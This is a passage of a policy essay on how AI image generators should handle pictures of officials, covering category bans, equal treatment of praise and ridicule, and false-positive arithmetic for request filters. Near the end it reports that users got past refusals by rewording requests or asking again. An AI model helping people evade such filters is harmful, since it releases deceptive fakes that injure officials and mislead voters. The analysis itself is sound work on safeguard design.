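A short list of forbidden subjects is the easiest rule to explain and to test, because users can know in advance what the generator will refuse and outsiders can check whether it does. With such a list, developers can also answer the objection that every refusal is censorship. Full Fact's *Censorship, public safety and the limits of free speech* discusses Grok's sexualised pictures and Elon Musk's accusation that the British government wanted to curb free speech. The charity replied that the case was "entirely about public safety and the protection of fundamental personal freedoms." Nobody needs a sexual fake of a minister to criticise her, so banning such pictures barely restricts political debate.

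Election-security researchers want a second category. Ahmed proposes that companies treat election content as cautiously as they already treat other sensitive topics, and apply the same safeguards in a chatbot's fast and slow modes. False voting information is a good candidate for a fixed category because election officials can confirm the correct date or polling place.

But the list would allow some of the worst pictures in the table. The picture of a mayor in handcuffs isn't sexual, and it doesn't directly interfere with voting unless it links her arrest to the vote. The picture of tears is in neither category. Whether the kiss is allowed depends on the wording, since xAI's rule covers any "intimate or sexual context" and people will disagree about whether a kiss on a golf course is intimate.

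A developer could add "false arrests" and "invented distress" to the list. Each addition would be sensible, but a company that adds a category after every scandal will eventually have a list too long for most users to remember. At some point it would be simpler to ask whether the scene could pass for real and would matter if somebody believed it.

### Must praise and ridicule get the same treatment?

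Some people would allow ridicule of officials and restrict flattery, because leaders already have photographers, press offices and loyal broadcasters, and citizens who mock them don't. Anika Collier Navaroli, a professor at Columbia Journalism School, objected when Andrew Cuomo's campaign for mayor of New York used AI video of him, although the video wasn't meant to fool voters. She told Columbia Journalism Review that it was "normalizing something that's going to be really bad when used in malicious ways".

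If so, a leader who orders a war-hero picture for his own account may be making deceptive fakes seem more acceptable. But a comedian who puts the same leader in a clown suit may be doing the same, and nobody has measured either effect. The argument from power is stronger. It gives a good reason to protect ridicule, but refusing flattery would do little to help the citizen who wants to make a joke, because the leader's staff would use another tool.

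The opposite policy, which allows flattery and restricts ridicule as Midjourney's written rules do, is even harder to defend. A company may prefer a polite website, but requiring politeness toward officials gives the powerful what they ask for.

A generator also can't reliably distinguish praise from ridicule, since a supporter and a critic who want a picture of the president as pope may type identical prompts. A rule that treats supporters and critics differently would reward users who hide their opinions. Treating them the same is therefore more practical as well as fairer.

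The rule should apply to believable scenes too, so a developer should either draw both a false arrest and a false rescue or refuse both. The harms differ because the arrest injures a particular person and the rescue mostly misleads the public. That difference could justify helping the injured person faster, for instance by blocking further copies of the fake, but it doesn't justify drawing the rescue while refusing the arrest.

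Wording a rule the same way for every official won't guarantee equal results. The Oversight Board found the difference even though no company is known to have instructed its chatbot to treat repressive governments leniently. To check for unequal results, a developer would have to send the generator matched requests, such as a leader charging into battle and the same leader running away, and compare how often it complies with each.

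### What a filter's mistakes cost

Five of the six rules need a filter to decide which requests to stop, and its mistakes can be far more common than its accuracy would lead people to expect. Suppose 1,000 people ask for a picture of an official and 50 of them intend to deceive somebody. A share that low is plausible, since Fortune (2024) reported six weeks before the 2024 American election that voters were mostly seeing absurd AI pictures, such as Trump riding a cat with an assault rifle. But that describes what people posted, and nobody outside the companies knows what people request.

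Suppose the filter catches 90% of the deceptive requests and wrongly flags 10% of the legitimate ones. It then flags 45 of the 50 deceptive requests and 95 of the 950 legitimate ones, so 68% of the 140 flagged requests are legitimate. Even with a low error rate, most flags fall on legitimate requests because there are 19 of them for every deceptive one.

The share of mistaken flags rises as deceptive requests become rarer. If only 10 of 1,000 requests were deceptive, the same filter would flag 9 of them and 99 legitimate ones, so 92% of its flags would be mistakes. For half the flags to be correct in the original example, the developer would have to cut the share of legitimate requests flagged from 10% to about 4.7%.

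What happens to the 140 depends on whether the developer refuses flagged requests or turns them into drawings.

| Outcome on the first request | Refuse flagged requests | Draw flagged requests |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate users who get a photorealistic picture | 855 | 855 |
| Legitimate users who get a drawing | 0 | 95 |
| Legitimate users who get nothing | 95 | 0 |
| Deceptive users who get a photorealistic picture | 5 | 5 |
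| Deceptive users who get a drawing | 0 | 45 |
| Deceptive users who get nothing | 45 | 0 |

Refusal blocks 95 legitimate pictures to stop 45 deceptive ones. This is worthwhile if one deceptive picture does more harm than losing about two legitimate ones, and most people would accept that tradeoff for fake arrests. Drawing looks much better than refusal because all 95 legitimate users get something, and deceptive users get no more photorealistic pictures than they would under refusal.

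Drawing has less of an advantage if users can get a photorealistic version by asking again. Suppose 57 of the 95 legitimate users are happy with a drawing, the other 38 needed realism, and 9 of the 45 deceptive users get a photorealistic version on a second request, as Pearl did. Compared with a refusal that nobody gets around, drawing saves 57 legitimate pictures and releases 9 more fakes. It is the better choice only if a fake does less harm than the loss of about six legitimate pictures (57 divided by 9). A fake of the dancing senator surely does less harm than that. Many people would say a fake of a mayor in handcuffs on the eve of a vote does not, so a developer that draws such scenes has to make sure the second request fails.

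But people get around refusals too. In the study by Greene and colleagues, when OpenAI blocked one wording of a request, it allowed the other wording 75% of the time. If every refused user in the example tried once more with the same success rate, about 34 of the 45 deceptive users would get through, along with 71 of the 95 legitimate ones. Refusals would then release more fakes than the drawings did.

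The calculation also treats every cartoon as harmless and every refused joke as an equal loss. A cartoon with the wrong election date can still keep somebody from voting, so the developer should refuse that request even if drawing cartoons is the better general policy. If most of the 95 mistakenly flagged requests came from people mocking the government, the filter is biased against the government's critics, and the developer will discover this only by reading those requests.
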